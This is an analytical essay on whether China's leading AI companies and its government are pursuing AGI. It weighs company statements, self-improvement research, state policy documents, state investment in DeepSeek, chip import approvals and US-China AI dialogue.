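Talking about AGI helps all four companies commercially. The goal attracts researchers who could earn well elsewhere, gives shareholders a reason to accept losses, and encourages cloud customers to expect that they will need much more computing. Qian wrote in ChinaTalk that Chinese AI companies and scientists, like American ones, talk about AGI for mixed reasons, including commercial positioning and matching the state's rhetoric. She noted that Zhang Peng of Zhipu gave his account of how to build AGI shortly before the company's share listing.

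The timing of Tang's letter on AGI gives good reason to suspect a commercial motive. He published it on 11 July, about two weeks after Zhipu's share price peaked and while the company was selling new shares. But the shares had already risen from HK$116.20 when trading began in January to HK$2,980 on 26 June, and they were back at HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). If Tang wrote the letter to support the shares, it didn't work for long. Alibaba's shares also fell heavily in a year when Wu repeated that he was pursuing superintelligence. An executive who cared only about the share price would by now have had reason to try a different message.

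The recruitment motive is different because it partly commits a company to pursuing AGI. In the text on Gelonghui, Liang says that DeepSeek's first few dozen employees never thought about getting rich or going public, and that anyone who did would not have joined. Such people can leave if the company turns to advertising and shopping assistants, so a founder who hires with the promise of AGI has a practical reason to keep working on it, whatever he thinks of the odds.

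Liang also told the investors that a company's vision is what it does, not what it says or hangs on the wall. By that standard, his record is fairly good. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, leaving it about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and 35 times cheaper for output text. Liang estimates that the company gives up a lot of income by charging so little. He also made his first outside investors accept a five-year ban on selling, which would put off anyone who wanted a quick profit.

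DeepSeek and Liang also gained from these choices. Low prices win customers and hurt competitors, and a widely shared chart from Artificial Analysis marked what people call the "DeepSeek death zone", where a rival that is neither better nor cheaper will struggle to survive. The company's value also rose sharply between its two funding rounds, so Liang's own investment has gained a lot on paper. A founder who planned to dominate the market first and raise prices later might have done most of the same things. That plan would not explain as well DeepSeek's lack of interest in keeping the many users it gained in 2025, because a company with such a plan would need those users.

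Alibaba is spending more, but its spending is weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI. Its AI laboratory and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the September quarter, compared with a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier, according to 饶. Part of the spending went to better models and part to the computing behind its consumer app, which Alibaba would want to keep popular whether or not it was pursuing superintelligence. The spending is consistent with Wu's statements but does not confirm them.

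Zhipu and Moonshot fall between the two. Zhipu has assigned most of a large sum to models and self-training but has had little time to spend it. Moonshot must have lost users when it retreated from its consumer business in 2024. Its annualized sales later rose from US$300 million in June to US$1 billion by early October, so the decision now looks commercially sensible as well.

### Work on models that improve themselves

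The four companies have taken different approaches to recursive self-improvement, the line of research that matters most to a race.

Alibaba has published the most specific result, from its month-long experiment with Qwen 3.8 Max. Zhipu has committed money to the aim but has not reported a comparable experiment. DeepSeek has done neither, but Liang plans to build its next model for its own developers first. If the model speeds up their work, that could matter more than a single demonstration. Moonshot has said the least on the subject. Qian groups it with Zhipu and MiniMax as companies that are increasingly investing in AI agents that write code.

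Such agents make a company's motives hard to judge, because it can both sell them to programmers and use them to build its next model. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Qian notes that MiniMax didn't describe this as self-improvement, and that its Chinese peers regard it as a purely commercial company. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced that one of its systems had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but it presented the research in the language of the government's AI Plus programme. Searching Chinese announcements for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" would therefore miss some relevant work.

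The 80% covers only code, and writing code is only part of research. A model can write most of a company's programs while people still decide which experiments are worth running, and those decisions may be what limits the speed of progress. Yao made a related point at AGI-Next, saying that self-learning had already begun and would advance gradually, but that researchers had yet to define what a self-learning system should try to achieve.

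At the same event, Lin, then the technical head of Qwen, thought automating AI research might not need much self-learning, since training models could become a standard and even replaceable process. He thought it mattered more for AI to understand its users. Eight months later, after Lin had stepped down, Wu presented self-improvement as central to Alibaba's plans. Either the company's view changed or Wu and Lin had never quite agreed. In both cases, a chief executive's speech may not reflect what the researchers under him consider important.

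The shortage of chips makes this work harder, because automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and a company with 20 times as much computing power can run many more tests. Qian argues that the shortage gives Chinese scientists a reason to prefer theories in which AGI comes from robots and the physical world, where China's factories would be an advantage. Yet Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all working on self-improvement through software, where the Americans' larger stock of chips matters most. This suggests that they think the method works and don't want to be far behind when somebody else proves it, since a theory chosen to suit their position would more likely have favored robots.

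## What the Chinese state says about AGI

The heads of China's leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, but Chinese officials rarely do. When a state document uses the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the document's weight depends on who issued it, because some official texts bind ministries and others are not binding at all.

The Politburo sets the direction for the Party and the state, often in phrases too brief to implement directly. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into plans that ministries and provinces must follow, and the national legislature approves each five-year plan. Ministries and cities then choose projects to support. A scientist who writes in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, has no such power, but the paper is unlikely to print an essay that the leadership finds objectionable.

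| Text | Issued by | How the term appears | Target or money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI plan, 2017 | State Council | One research subject among many | A 2030 goal for AI as a whole |
| Meeting summary, April 2023 | Politburo | One sentence, no definition | None |
| Measures on general AI, 2023 | Beijing city government | In the title, mainly for large models | Pooled and subsidised computing power |
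| General AI task list, August 2023 | Industry ministry | In the title, for large models and their uses | Twelve tasks for 2025, no sum of money |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | State Council | Absent | Over 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | One phrase, no definition | None |

### One sentence from the Politburo

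Before 2023, general AI was a minor subject in Chinese policy. Fynn Heide wrote in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mentioned general systems. At the start of April 2023, the science ministry was still launching a major AI project covering digital manufacturing and medical care, according to a Chinese brokerage's note on economic policy.

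On 28 April the Politburo held a regular meeting on the economy. The official summary contained one sentence on general AI, which Heide translated in full. The leaders attached importance to developing general AI, to building an "innovation ecosystem" and to preventing risks. No earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. The sentence has more authority than anything else in the official record on the subject, but it includes no date, budget, definition or responsible agency.

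Readers who took the term to mean AGI often had a modest idea of it. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* explained it as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". The brokerage's analysts defined it more strongly, as machines that think and do many kinds of work as people do. Yet the seven industries they told investors to watch were smart cars, homes, appliances, buildings, medical care, elder care and education.

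State newspapers didn't settle the meaning either. The People's Daily article that followed the meeting favoured the weaker reading, but Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. ChatGPT had considerable universality in 2023 but very little autonomy, so this definition describes more advanced AI than the one in People's Daily. Neither newspaper required a system to match people across nearly all mental work.

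The term may since have shifted towards the stronger meaning. In a 2025 essay on the state-media site Huanqiu, the term refers to systems that learn efficiently and can set and complete their own tasks in complex, changing environments. The essay treats today's large models as the foundation for such systems, which implies that none exist yet.

### What cities and the industry ministry did

Beijing's city government published two documents on general AI within weeks of the Politburo's meeting. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to pool and subsidise computing, and wanted to bring in capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine organisations joined a similar partnership for training data.

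The city also backed basic research on reasoning, agents and other possible routes to general AI. Heide saw all this as a clear shift towards the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. Research on new routes does more than help companies sell chatbots, so Beijing's documents are fairly good evidence that some officials wanted to go beyond the models of 2023. But the city is home to many of China's leading AI companies and institutes, so it had reason to help them whatever its officials thought of AGI.

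Anhui and Guangdong provinces also announced programmes under the name of general AI. According to ChinaTalk, local governments were pooling computing power and data for research on large models, and some discussed brain-inspired AI and models that reason about cause and effect. Their detailed plans still favoured uses such as healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

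Local officials can use the term "general AI" very broadly. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) invited applications for work on "new-generation" general AI in five fields: embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. Scientists such as Zhu Songchun consider some of these fields essential to AGI. But the embodied intelligence section also covers robots' hands, joints and batteries, so a battery maker with no interest in building intelligent systems could take part.

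The national industry ministry (MIIT) gave the most exact account of what it wanted. Its August 2023 call for work on general AI and other future industries, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业* (2023), was the funding round that ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited. It worked more like a contest than a grant. The ministry would shortlist up to five applicants for each task, give them up to two years, and choose up to three winners after outside testing. Its list of general AI tasks named no sum, and it asked the local authorities and other bodies that recommended applicants to provide more funds and resources.

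The list has twelve tasks, in three groups of four:

1. **Foundations:** AI chips, computing clusters, training data and software to control risks.
2. **Products:** large models for language, speech, images and several kinds of data at once.
3. **Applications:** manufacturing, public services, scientific research and information security.

The ministry wanted language models to reach an advanced world level in Chinese and English by 2025, to do well on more than 30 benchmarks, and to be used in car dashboards, robots or voice assistants. It also wanted at least ten manufacturers to use the industrial models. None of the twelve targets required a system to match a person's general ability, so the ministry was using "general AI" to mean large models and their applications.

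The computing target, the clusters of 1,024 chips that the Skeptic had cited, was also small. The ministry wanted a total capacity of more than 500 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and at least half a petaflop from each training chip. At that minimum, 1,024 chips would supply about 512 petaflops. DeepSeek's parent fund had already bought ten times as many chips. The target was a minimum, and the ministry may have wanted companies to prove their equipment on a modest cluster before they built a bigger one. But officials who expected AGI to need enormous clusters would probably have asked for more.

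By 2025, MIIT no longer treated general AI as one of its future industries. Its call on future industries, *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), covers quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen. MIIT issued a separate call for AI, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), whose stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI in industry.

The new call was more ambitious about hardware. In the guide for applicants, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), the ministry asked for chips by 2027 that could train large models with at least 90% of the performance of the world's advanced training chips. Such chips would be useful to a company that wanted AGI, but also to one that only wanted to sell software to steelworks.

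### Gao Wen and Xi Jinping on taking the lead

Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Lab, has come closer than any of these plans to describing AI development as a race. The remarks about strong AI and great power competition that ChinaTalk's Believer quoted come from his article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in People's Daily on 24 February 2025. Strong AI usually means a machine with general, human-like intelligence. In the full Chinese text, which Laoyaoba carries, Gao expected strong AI to disrupt every field and wrote that whoever made the breakthrough first would take the leading role in future development.

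Gao's essay therefore met three of the five tests. He took strong AI seriously as a goal, thought coming first mattered a great deal, and described a contest between great powers. The essay didn't clearly meet the second test, on timing, because he placed the effects of strong AI in the "longer-term future". He expected large models to remain the main route to AGI for the foreseeable future.

His advice was more ordinary than his warning. He wanted the state to mobilise the whole country's resources for large models, computer vision, domestic chips, a national computing network, and AI in phones, cars and medicine. He also wanted more support for open-source models, which would help foreign rivals if the first to reach strong AI did take the lead. He urged China to replace foreign AI chips, and he had an interest in the outcome because Pengcheng Lab is a partner of Huawei, which designs such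 chips.

The essay appeared in a series on Xi's thought, so the leadership evidently accepted it as a respectable opinion. It is good evidence that talk of an AI race is acceptable in official Chinese debate. But Gao signed it as an engineer and laboratory director, and no ministry has to act on it.

Two months later, Xi addressed the Politburo at its first study session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Specialists who cite this session stress Xi's instruction to keep AI application-oriented. But according to the official Chinese summary, he also said that China could seize the lead and win an advantage in AI only through breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He admitted that China had weaknesses in these areas and wanted it to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software.

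Xi's words matter far more than Gao's, and they contradict any claim that Beijing cares only about diffusion, because he also wants breakthroughs in basic theory. His remarks on chips suggest, however, that at least part of his reason was to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology.

### AI Plus and Gong Ke's explanation

The State Council's AI Plus document, issued in August 2025, set targets for the use of AI. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, discussed the document at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "You cannot find any words talking about AGI" in it, he said, as transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said this was because the government put more emphasis on the adoption of AI in production and daily life, not because it failed to understand the importance of AGI.

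The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can meet both targets with AI that already exists. The targets are the best evidence in the record that China is not racing to build AGI, because they carry the State Council's authority and set dates by which the central government can judge ministries and provinces. If the State Council had thought AGI would arrive before 2030 and decide the contest between great powers, it would have been strange to measure success by how many people have smart devices.

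The document's omission of AGI is weaker evidence that Beijing lacks interest in it than it seems. Gong said that the document doesn't mention chips either, and nobody concludes from this that Beijing has no interest in chips. But chips appear in many other official texts with targets and a great deal of money behind them, as in the industry ministry's guide and the US$47 billion semiconductor fund. The public record contains no comparable programme for AGI.

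Gong isn't a government spokesman, and he had reason to make Chinese policy sound unthreatening because he was speaking to foreign business leaders on a panel moderated by China's state broadcaster. But his account matches the targets, and he could have left out the government's understanding of AGI if he only wanted to reassure foreigners.

Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom ChinaTalk's Skeptic quoted on competition, also leads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which would be a natural body to direct a national AGI programme. According to ChinaTalk, he said on the same occasion as the competition remark that China "will not blindly follow trends".

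### The five-year plan's single phrase

The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. The plan sets priorities for the whole economy until 2030. General AI appears in a section on models and algorithms, at the end of a list of technologies such as agents and embodied intelligence.

Specialists commenting on the plan in *Forum* (2026), a collection from Stanford University's DigiChina, translated the phrase differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read it as a call to explore the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, translated it as the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" and said that "general" describes the tool's uses, whereas American definitions stress human-like intelligence.

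The rest of the section gives Triolo some support. Another sentence promotes general-purpose large models, which Chinese companies already sell. If tongyong rengong zhineng meant only such models, the government would have little need to explore paths to it. The term therefore probably refers to something that doesn't exist yet, though it may not mean a system that can match people at nearly everything.

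Even on that reading, the commitment is small. The document lists detailed programmes for AI Plus in six areas, from science to consumer goods, but no programme, date or budget for general AI. The government's work report for 2026, published in the same month, didn't mention AGI. Costigan concluded that AGI "isn't pressing enough to be included in the one-year plan". This pattern fits an aim that officials expect to pursue for many years, not one they hope to reach before a rival does.

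AI as a whole has become far more important in Chinese planning. Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of it in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. He also noted military language, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and a reference to "fierce international competition". The leadership sees advanced technology as a contest with other countries, which partly meets the fourth test. But the contest covers chips, software and robots as well as AI, and China could win much of it without AGI.

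The passages on computing may matter more than the phrase on general AI. The government promised to study whether to build ultra-large computing clusters, which a developer could use to train much bigger models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China drew attention to a different project, a national network that sends work to underused data centres. Such a network is less useful for training one very large model than for serving many customers, because chips in distant places are hard to combine for a single task. A decision to build the big clusters and reserve them for one or two developers would be much better evidence of an AGI programme than another mention of general AI in a plan.

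### Two names for one dialogue

American officials introduced the word "superintelligence" into relations with China in September 2026. Xi and Trump had already agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after Xi's return visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

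China's foreign ministry announced what was clearly the same agreement under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". HK01 reported that, by the ministry's account, the two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet next in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When journalists asked about the American term on 26 September, a ministry spokesperson said China respected it and would look for common ground, according to the Korean service of China's state radio. Two days later, in another answer, the ministry again referred to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

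The ministry therefore had a chance to adopt the word and chose not to. Officials may doubt that superintelligence is coming, or they may not want a name that commits China to an American view of the future. They may also prefer a broader subject, because China wants AI governance to cover poorer countries' access to the technology and wants the United Nations to be the main forum. The choice of name doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

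The American and Chinese agendas for talks on AI are more alike than the terms the two governments use. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In early October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster suggested that the November meeting could work on standards for grading AI risks. A country can want to discuss either subject without pursuing superintelligence, since another country's runaway agents could harm it too.

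Chinese officials have kept to their own wording since then. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, speaking about developing countries, said AI should enter real settings and solve practical problems, Lianhe Zaobao reported. His wording closely resembles that of AI Plus.

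In November, Bessent still used the American name, speaking of a "new dialogue with China on SI", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. That week Wang asked American visitors for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many matters as security questions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). On 16 November reporters asked the ministry about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another spokeswoman, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't form exclusive blocs around it, Jiemian reported.

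None of these reported remarks presents AGI or superintelligence as a Chinese goal. Diplomats have reasons to talk about cooperation, so their statements are much weaker evidence of domestic priorities than AI Plus or the five-year plan. But they show that Beijing hasn't adopted the language of a superintelligence race, even when Washington used it.

### What silence can and cannot prove

Governments, like people, leave out a goal when it doesn't suit the occasion. At Davos, the moderator asked Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, about a Chinese approach that focuses on diffusion and doesn't mention AGI. She talked about factories, shops and robotaxis. Her answer gave no hint that Moonshot's founder had called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

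The fact that Beijing's public plans contain few references to AGI is good evidence against a national drive for AGI only if such a drive would have produced more of them. An open drive would involve thousands of officials, who would need instructions. Someone might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that Beijing has begun an open drive. If it had, there might be a 10% chance that its public plans would contain as little about AGI as they do. If it hadn't, the chance might be 95%. Under these assumptions, the plans lower the estimate from 20% to less than 3%.

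The official record is strong evidence against a public mobilisation but almost none against a secret programme, because the managers of a secret programme would try to keep it out of public plans. If those plans would look just as quiet nine times in ten when a secret programme existed, the same person should lower a 20% suspicion only to about 19%. The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend much on their exact values.

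China's "two bombs, one satellite" programme produced the country's first nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The government kept much of it secret while it was under way, so a reader of its published plans would have missed it. Xi sometimes invokes the programme, but ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that he had done so only in general terms and had not started a comparable effort for AGI. An AGI programme on the scale of the American companies' efforts would be harder to conceal, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, though a small research group would be much easier to hide.

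Public texts reveal even less about what the leaders privately believe. A committee drafts them, and a phrase such as tongyong rengong zhineng is useful because members who expect human-level machines and members who want better software can both accept it. The sentence in the five-year plan might read the same whether Xi thinks AGI is five years away or fifty.

Warnings about AI may be better evidence of belief in AGI than plans are. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that people have no reason to fear extreme risks from AI unless they think truly transformative AI is possible. If so, the Qiushi article about an "intelligence explosion" suggests that at least some people close to the leadership take the possibility seriously. But "risk" has several meanings in Chinese policy. When the Politburo asked for risk prevention in 2023, Beijing's city government responded partly with security reviews for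 models that could sway public opinion, and officials can worry about that danger without believing in AGI.

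## How the state and the companies influence each other

China's five-year plan mentions general AI in one phrase and sets no budget for it, while Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu call AGI their companies' main goal. That difference may not last. Founders who meet the country's leaders could persuade them that AGI is close and deserves a national effort. Officials decide which companies may import chips, release a chatbot to the public or list shares, so they could instead push the companies towards factory software.

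### Meetings with the leaders

In January 2025 Liang attended a symposium at which Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on government policy. State television showed him among academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates, according to Fidelity. The next month he and other entrepreneurs met Xi Jinping. Liang had told an interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, so the officials who invited him could easily have known this.

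The invitations are better evidence of interest in DeepSeek than in its goal. The company had just built a leading model cheaply, and any government would want to know how. Public accounts of the two meetings don't mention AGI. If Liang argued for it, he didn't get it into that year's plans, which still favoured AI Plus. He probably gained some protection, since local officials would be less willing to cause trouble for someone who had just met Xi.

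Other executives have made the case for AGI to less senior officials. At a Tencent event in Beijing in June 2026, Yao Shunyu said, "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organisation", according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. Local authorities co-hosted the event, and senior Beijing officials took part. Yao called this a personal goal. He also recommended small, efficient models for everyday tasks, which a city official would find easier to support. The event shows that an executive can argue for AGI in front of officials, but it is not evidence that the officials agreed with him.

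The people who arrange official visits also influence what the leaders see of AI. In February 2026 Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing, where he watched two robotic hands thread a needle. The park's exhibits included brain implants and chips designed for nuclear missiles. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a New York Times report, said Xi told his audience there that China should use its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. A national AGI project would need that ability, but the same report said the leadership prioritises more immediate uses of AI.

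### What state money buys

A state fund might buy shares in an AI company because it wants AGI, a strong domestic industry or a say in what the company does. A fund that wanted AGI would probably invest a lot and protect research that earns no money. One that wanted a strong industry would spread its money across many companies. One that wanted control would care more about voting and veto rights than the size of its stake.

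The national AI fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, less than 2% of the money raised, 郑 reported. In July 2026, company records showed that the fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网. Unlike the larger outside investors, the fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

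These terms suggest that the fund wanted some influence, but they give it little. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter analysis, concluded that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. That overstates the vote's power, because Liang controls nearly all the other votes. A small stake could still matter if it came with a veto over major decisions, but none of these reports mentions one.

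The fund invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round. DeepSeek's issue of new shares would have cut a 0.28% stake to about 0.23%, but the fund ended up with 0.39%, so it seems to have bought shares directly both times. If this is the US$8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups that RAND described, it has put less than 4% of its money into DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, which looks more like support for an industry than a bet on AGI.

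Other state-linked investors put in far more. The state's share of the funding rose from about 2% in the first round to 27%, or roughly 28 billion yuan, in the second. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, each contributed between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网, which cited The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Most of this money came without voting rights and so gave the state no formal power over DeepSeek.

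Two chipmakers, SMIC and ChangXin Memory, also invested. They would benefit if DeepSeek's models ran well on Chinese hardware, which again suggests industrial aims.

None of the reported terms mentions AGI, but Liang had repeatedly told the investors that he was committed to it, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The state fund invested knowing this, which is decent evidence that it accepts AGI as the goal of a successful company. Jiang also reported earlier speculation that the state's semiconductor fund would lead the first round. Liang led it himself, which kept the state's part small.

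Other state support is even broader. Zhipu had talked about AGI for years when state-led funds invested in it in March 2025, but a fund that only wanted a stake in a promising AI company also had good reason to invest. Bank of China announced in January 2025 that it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. Much of a bank's support comes as loans, which suit a data centre with paying customers better than AGI research with no clear end date.

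Economists cited by Enikos estimated that state-guided funds put more than US$184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Nearly all of that period came before the Politburo first promoted general AI, so even a total this large is little evidence of state funding for AGI.

### "A single cent"

According to the unconfirmed transcript of DeepSeek's meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, one investor asked Liang whether the company could learn from an organisation such as Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T. Liang replied that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needed to make money from its work because "the government won't give me a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. In mid-June, the press reported the state fund's investment.

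The fund's investment contradicts Liang's remark only if "give" includes buying shares, in which case the remark was out of date within weeks. Liang was explaining why DeepSeek has to make money, and denying that he had a patron who would pay for research whether or not it led to a product. The fund bought shares that it can sell at a profit, and there is no report that it promised to cover DeepSeek's losses. It also invested only about a twentieth of what Liang put in himself, so DeepSeek could probably have managed without it.

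By October the remark no longer described DeepSeek's funding well, since state-linked investors had supplied about 19% of the money from the two rounds combined. Most of these investors are companies that expect a return, however, so DeepSeek may still operate without government grants.

### Imported chips and Huawei's chips

Chips give officials more leverage than money does, because leading Chinese developers now find good chips harder to get than investors.

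Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China. In early January Beijing told companies to stop buying it for the time being, and a week later it limited purchases to special cases such as university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Officials said companies should buy the chips only when "necessary" but did not define the word. Alibaba and ByteDance had each been ready to order more than 200,000 of the chips.

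In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips after all, provided they said how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total for all companies might be under 200,000, and that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries by August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

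Under Beijing's conditions for the July purchases, companies could use the H200 only to train models and had to run the finished models on Chinese chips, as 권 reported in *중, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (2026). This is evidence that officials also want more capable models, because if they cared only about diffusion, they would have had little reason to reserve for training some of the best chips available.

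Beijing's rule allows Nvidia chips only for training large models, a task for which Chinese chips are much less suitable than they are for running finished ones. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease the training shortage temporarily while it worked towards self-sufficiency. Both aims are consistent with years of ordinary competition, so the rule isn't necessarily evidence that Beijing wants AGI.

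The approvals give officials a lot of power over individual companies. Permission to buy 20,000 H200s would roughly double DeepSeek's computing power. Officials could favour the company with the most ambitious research, or the one that has done most for Chinese factories. Nobody has reported whether telling officials that the chips are for building AGI helps a company get approval.

According to ChinaTalk's account of the investor transcript, Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, apparently allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. If the state had chosen DeepSeek to lead a national AGI project, it would probably have made sure that DeepSeek had priority. Huawei seems instead to have favored its biggest customers.

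Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than those competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Chinese companies have also stockpiled and smuggled chips and built data centres abroad, according to RAND. These sources of computing power weaken Beijing's leverage from approving imports, but companies that depend on them face other risks, including American penalties.

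Huawei also needs DeepSeek. Customers will be slow to leave Nvidia if the best Chinese models run badly on Huawei's chips, so a well-known developer that adapts its software to those chips greatly helps Huawei and the government's plans for self-reliance. DeepSeek recently worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Liang told investors that his main reason for buying Huawei's chips was to support Chinese hardware.

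According to ChinaTalk, Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion but does not want to be "an out-and-proud part of China, Inc." By supporting Huawei, he can help Beijing with a goal officials have stated many times without changing DeepSeek's AGI research. Neither side has described such an arrangement, but it would explain why they get along without having to agree about AGI.

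### Licences and share listings

The 2023 licensing rules that delayed Baidu's Ernie cover only AI services offered to the public in China, and they don't mention AGI. Officials can therefore delay a company's income by withholding a licence, but they can't easily stop its research that way. This threat matters more to Alibaba, which has spent heavily on its consumer app, than to DeepSeek, which cares much less about its chatbot.

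Share listings may give officials more power over the companies. Khaleej Times reported in October that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, but had not settled the timing or size. Regulators would have to approve the listing. DeepSeek's first private investors, including Tencent and CATL, are barred from selling their shares for five years, but the ban ends early if the company lists, so a delay could leave them unable to sell. They have no votes, but they would have a strong reason to urge Liang to stay on good terms with regulators. CITIC Securities also has an interest, because an entity under it supplied about 7.7% of the second round, according to Yicai Global.

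Zhipu's planned mainland listing, which Semafor reported would fund its pursuit of AGI, may be a better test of what regulators think of that goal. If they approve the listing, Chinese investors will be able to fund the work. But regulators could approve it because Zhipu's sales are growing and China wants strong technology companies, so approval would be clearer evidence that they tolerate the goal than that they support it.

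### The campaign that began in 2020

The state has overruled large technology companies before. Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, shortly before Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was due to list its shares at a company valuation of about US$300 billion. Officials halted the listing. In 2021 regulators began a campaign against what they called the "disorderly expansion of capital". They investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and later fined it US$1.2 billion. New rules also destroyed much of the business of two large tutoring companies, New Oriental and TAL.

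Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, came under scrutiny after he posted a Tang dynasty poem that some readers took as criticism of the state, according to Afra Wang's *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*. Her account is commentary, not a full history of the campaign, but such events help explain the silence she noticed among founders.

The campaign shows that the state can stop a huge listing at short notice and make founders careful about what they say. It is weaker evidence that the state can redirect a company's research. Officials forced companies to give up businesses and pay fines, which is much easier than making researchers produce good ideas about something they don't want to study. Alibaba was working on large models in 2021, at the height of the campaign, so political pressure didn't end that research.

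Silence about superintelligence would also be hard to interpret. If officials objected to the word, Wu could drop it and keep the same engineers working on self-improving models. Outsiders would have less evidence of his goal and might wrongly conclude that he had abandoned it.

A similar campaign against AI companies would do the state more harm today. Officials saw Ant as a danger to the financial system and Didi as a danger to data security, whereas DeepSeek helps China cope with American export controls. State-linked investors have put nearly 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek and would share the losses. Officials also couldn't take back the models DeepSeek has already published, because anyone can copy them.

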